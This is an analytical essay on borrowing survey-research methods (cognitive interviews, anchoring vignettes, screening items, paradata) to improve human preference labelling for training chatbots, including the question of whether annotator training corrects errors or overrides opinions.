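In 1994, Stanley Presser and Johnny Blair compared four ways of testing a questionnaire: cognitive interviews, ordinary pretests, expert panels, and behavior coding, which counts events such as a respondent asking for clarification. They repeated each method to see whether it gave the same results. The most common problems they found were problems of meaning. Expert panels were the most cost-effective method, and cognitive interviews were less consistent across trials than expert panels or behavior coding.

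Counting the problems with a question doesn't show whether they make the answers worse. Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau (2012), in *Evaluating Survey Questions*, tested this with five sets of three questions. The questions within each set measured the same thing in different words. They ran 45 cognitive interviews, 15 for each version of the questionnaire, and counted a problem only when both the interviewer and an observer saw one. They also asked thousands of people the questions online and measured validity by how strongly the answers correlated with answers to a related question.

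Questions that caused more problems in the interviews tended to have lower validity (a correlation of −0.56, or −0.72 when adjusted for differences between the groups). Experts' ratings didn't show this relationship; if anything, the questions they disliked had slightly higher validity. The interviews worked best on three questions about diet. Nine of 15 people had trouble saying how concerned they were on a scale from 0 to 9, while nobody had trouble choosing between caring "strongly", "somewhat", "a little" and "not at all". The second version also correlated more strongly with support for healthy eating (0.40, against 0.28 for the first).

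This is encouraging, but much of the evidence comes from the diet questions. Without them, the correlation of −0.72 falls to about −0.37, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with only 12 questions. Yan and colleagues also deliberately damaged one question in each of two groups. The interviews identified one of the two, because six people had trouble with it instead of three or four, but the online answers to that question were no less valid than the others.

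Interviewers often disagreed about which questions were bad, with correlations of only 0.14 to 0.33 between them. This is probably partly because the samples were small. Each person saw only a third of the questions, so an interviewer who spoke to seven or eight people tested each question on two or three of them. In an earlier comparison that Yan and colleagues cite, the correlation between two organizations' interview results was much higher, at 0.68.

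Maitland (2015), in *A Comparison Of Ex-ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions*, found almost the reverse when judging the methods by the accuracy of answers that could be checked against records. Expert review alone explained 36 per cent of the differences between questions, and cognitive interviews alone explained 7 per cent. Interviews did better than experts at predicting which questions people would skip. According to the abstract of *How do question evaluation methods compare in predicting problems* (2018), the methods also performed somewhat differently on subjective and objective questions. "Which response is more helpful?" is subjective, so the results of Yan and colleagues are probably more relevant, but a developer would be wise to use both experts and interviews.

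Finding a problem with a survey question is easier than fixing it. In an experiment that Presser and colleagues describe, researchers used interviews and two kinds of expert assessment to test 83 questions, then rewrote the 12 that looked worst. The tests correctly predicted which original questions would cause trouble in a real survey. But in a split-ballot comparison with the originals, the rewritten questions generally did no better, perhaps because nobody had retested them before using them.

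Developers have barely tried cognitive interviews. Eckman and colleagues, in their 2026 course for survey researchers, list pretesting protocols among the things that machine learning lacks. In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024), some annotators comparing responses for a voice assistant found the task too open-ended, so the researchers added a list of criteria for them to consult. Revising a question after complaints is sensible, but it misses annotators who misread the question and are confident they understood it. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) reports think-aloud interviews with five students about a scale for rating AI explanations, which led to minor changes. Five interviews would miss a reading held by one person in ten 59 per cent of the time.

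No published study appears to have interviewed annotators about a preference question, revised it, and compared the labels from the two versions. The case for using cognitive interviews on preference questions therefore rests on evidence from surveys. The interviews are cheap compared with a half-million-dollar labelling contract. Yan and colleagues paid each participant $40, and at that rate 30 interviews would cost $1,200 plus the interviewers' time.

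### What people cannot report

Interviews are much less suited to finding order effects, because people often don't know what influenced them. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. An annotator who favours the second response because it comes second would presumably cite its clarity or tone instead. People can readily supply such reasons, as some annotators in Wu's experiment did when they defended responses they had rejected.

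Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed in 1980 that people report their thoughts accurately when those thoughts are still in short-term memory and talking doesn't change them. Someone adding up their doctor's visits can describe the count as they go. But people understand familiar words too quickly and automatically to describe the process, which is one reason interviewers ask respondents directly what a word means instead of waiting for them to mention it.

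Having people talk through their answers can also change how they answer. Paul Beatty found that people who were asked to elaborate had considerable difficulty settling on an answer, while people who were steered back to the question had little. An annotator who has to explain each choice to an interviewer will probably read both responses more carefully than usual, so interviews are likely to miss the shortcuts annotators normally take. A developer needs to randomize the order to detect an order effect, and to observe annotators at work to detect skimming.

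### Fixed examples and drifting scales

A developer can try to keep ratings steady by giving annotators calibration examples, which fix the meaning of the scale in advance by showing what a 2 or a 4 looks like. Survey researchers have another method, the anchoring vignette, in which respondents use the scale in their own way and researchers correct for the differences afterwards. Respondents rate themselves and a few fixed descriptions of imaginary people, and researchers compare each respondent's self-rating with the ratings that respondent gave the imaginary people.

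In the best-known demonstration, Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico in the early 2000s how much say they had in government. Chinese respondents gave themselves higher ratings than Mexican respondents did, but many also rated themselves below an imaginary person in a vignette who had no political influence. Once the researchers adjusted for how respondents rated the vignettes, Mexican respondents ranked higher.

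For annotators, the vignettes would be three fixed responses. Suppose two annotators rate them on a 1-to-5 scale, along with a new response.

| | Strict annotator | Lenient annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fixed response | 1 | 3 |
| Middling fixed response | 2 | 4 |
| Good fixed response | 4 | 5 |
| New response | 3 | 4 |
| Place of the new response | Between middling and good | Level with middling |

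The lenient annotator gives the new response a higher number, but the strict annotator thinks better of it. A developer can also detect drift this way by having the same annotator rate the fixed responses at the start and end of a session.

The correction works only if annotators apply the same standard to the fixed responses as to everything else and all see the fixed responses in the same way. The first assumption may fail when the fixed responses return every hour, because annotators may remember their earlier scores and repeat them while their other ratings drift. Alternating between sets of fixed responses of equal quality would help. No one seems to have published a test of anchoring vignettes on ratings of chatbot responses. Developers who collect only pairwise comparisons have little need for them, because an annotator's general strictness cancels out when comparing two responses.

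Calibration examples are more common in labelling. In *CEI* (2026), a test of how well language models understand what people imply, annotators got an example for each point on some of the rating scales. They had no practice round with feedback, which the paper lists as a limitation. So it is hard to know whether they used the examples as intended.

The main side effect of examples is to narrow what people look for. Eckman and colleagues describe survey experiments in which examples reminded respondents of things they would have left out, but examples of only common items led respondents to omit less common ones. They cite similar evidence from labelling, where annotators who followed the examples in their instructions too closely produced data that made models look better than they were. If every example of an unhelpful response in the guidelines is too long, annotators may overlook a short,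 evasive one.

### Shorter sessions and screening

Shorter labelling sessions might reduce shortcuts, since survey respondents take more of them as a questionnaire gets longer. The evidence from labelling is weaker, because the apparent decline in flagged tweets over a batch of 50 could be an accident of the tweets' order. Annotators may also need time to settle into a task, as Mathur and colleagues' translation raters seemed to. If so, cutting each batch into three could leave them less settled for most of their work, unless they keep their habits from one session to the next. A break within a session might reduce fatigue without this drawback, but a developer would have to test that.

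Screening is meant to remove careless annotators. Surveys use instructed-response items such as "Choose yellow below", which anyone who is reading can pass. As of 2024, Eckman and colleagues had not seen such items in labelling tasks. Labelling projects more often insert items with known answers or compare annotators with one another, which also penalizes careful annotators who disagree.

Suppose a developer requires annotators to agree with its own labels on at least 75 per cent of pairs. An annotator who clicks at random on a third of pairs, and otherwise gives the developer's answer, would agree on about 83 per cent and pass. A conscientious annotator who reads "helpful" as supportive, and so differs from the developer on 30 per cent of pairs, would fail with 70 per cent agreement.

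Removing outliers also makes the remaining data look more reliable than they are. In *CIG* (2026), people rated how much each remark added to a discussion. The researchers recruited two annotators per discussion, added a third if the first two agreed poorly, and then removed the outlier, dropping 10 of 88 people in total. Some of the ten may well have been careless, but removing the outlier raises agreement even when all three annotators are equally good. If agreement between any two of them varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.15, the best-matched pair's agreement will be about 0.13 higher than a typical pair's. Instructed-response items avoid both problems, though they catch only people who aren't reading at all.

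### Response times and other process data

Annotation software can record how long someone spends on each screen and where they move the mouse. Survey researchers call such records paradata and use them to find respondents who rush. When web surveys asked respondents who were answering too fast to slow down, the respondents did, and they were no more likely to quit. But slower answers may not be better, and annotators paid by the task may learn to wait a few seconds before clicking.

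Slow answers are harder to interpret. In one survey experiment that Presser and colleagues report, people took longer to give answers that turned out to be wrong, presumably because they were unsure. But people can also take longer because they are thinking carefully.

The same ambiguity appears in preference labelling. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked annotators' mouse movements as they read a prompt and two responses. Annotators reread a response in about half the trials, usually the one they then chose, and rarely returned to the prompt. Rereading was associated with higher agreement between annotators, and long reading times with lower agreement. The most likely explanation for the lower agreement is that closely matched pairs take longer to judge and also produce more disagreement. If so, discarding slow judgments would remove difficult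 pairs rather than the work of poor annotators.

Comparing each annotator's time with others' time on the same pair would be fairer. Mouse records can also show what interviews miss, such as whether someone who chose the first response ever reached the end of the second. They are useful alongside randomized order, which can detect a position effect but not show how it arose.

### Whether training corrects annotators or replaces their opinions

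Training can raise agreement a good deal, as it did in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project. In their course, Eckman and colleagues recommend that annotators pass a test before starting, that developers monitor agreement during the work, and that annotators report ambiguous instructions early so they can be improved.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, are more critical of what instructions do. They argue that developers tell annotators in advance how to interpret "good" behavior and then filter out or merge the disagreement that remains. The result reflects a narrow set of values, they say, even though people commonly describe it as learned from human preferences. They regard the process as part survey and part content moderation, since it also decides what a chatbot may say, and they want developers to disclose much more about it. (Frauke Kreuter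 helped write both the paper and the course.)

Both sides can cite the same numbers. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators choose the meal plan because they read "helpful" as informative, and 40 per cent choose the kinder response. Two random annotators then agree 52 per cent of the time. After training that defines "helpful" as informative, 95 per cent choose the meal plan, and agreement rises to about 90 per cent. The gap between the two responses' scores in a Bradley–Terry model grows from 0.405 to 2.94. Training has removed an error if the developer wanted informative responses, but if the developer wanted to know what people find helpful, it has erased the view of two-fifths of them, which no later analysis of the labels can recover.

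Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a way to tell these cases apart by asking what annotators are for. They may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or, as a representative sample of the public, they may have some authority to decide how the system behaves. The table applies these roles to rater training. Its questions follow Coyne's examples, but its two columns on training partly go beyond Coyne's argument.

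| Role | Suitable question | Training that removes error | Training that replaces the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's view | Which best fits company policy? | Worked examples and correction | None, since annotators' own opinions aren't wanted |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this true? | Practice in checking sources, tests with established answers | Teaching them the developer's belief where the facts are uncertain |
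| Evidence about a community's views | Would most people find this offensive? | Explaining the task and the screen | Worked examples of what counts as offensive |
| Authority | Should the system be able to produce this? | Explaining the task and its consequences | Any example with an approved answer |

OpenAI's InstructGPT team wrote in 2022 that it was aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers". The team tested how often annotators agreed with its own labels, which suits that aim. Anthropic's researchers wrote in the same year that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and they did not filter workers by agreement. However, the researchers discussed hard cases with the workers in a shared chat channel, which Coyne thinks reduced the workers' independence, perhaps unavoidably.

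Coyne calls a mixture of the first and last roles inconsistent, since a developer can't select and correct annotators to match its own views and then present their labels as the public's decision. Coyne recommends collecting data separately for different qualities. Annotators with relevant knowledge could judge whether a dosage is right, a representative group could judge what is offensive, and the developer itself could decide the tone of voice. This seems right in principle, though it costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts. Coyne accepts that being hired isn't enough to give annotators the authority role. They would need to be a random or representative sample, and the developer would have to agree to be bound by their decisions.

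Leaving annotators untrained also influences their labels. Without a definition of "helpful", annotators may take one from the previous question or the screen layout, much as survey respondents did with the Monetary Control Bill. Similarly, Coyne argues that when instructions are vague, some annotators will guess what the company wants and others will apply their own standards, so the labels will mix the two.

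It is hard to explain a word like "helpful" to annotators without dictating their answers, because any definition favours some responses. Belson's last step can help separate misunderstanding from disagreement. An annotator who hears the question explained and says "I thought you meant something else" had misunderstood it. If the annotator instead says "I see what you want, but I still think the other response is better", further training would override a real opinion, much as people in the driving game learned to apply a rule they only partly shared.

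A developer can also measure the effect of training by giving a random tenth of annotators only the question and instructions for using the screen, without worked examples or feedback. If the two groups differ mostly on factual errors that an expert can confirm, training is probably helping annotators notice mistakes. If they differ on whether a worried relative needs a meal plan or some reassurance, the developer has chosen an answer for annotators through the training and should say so when describing the data.
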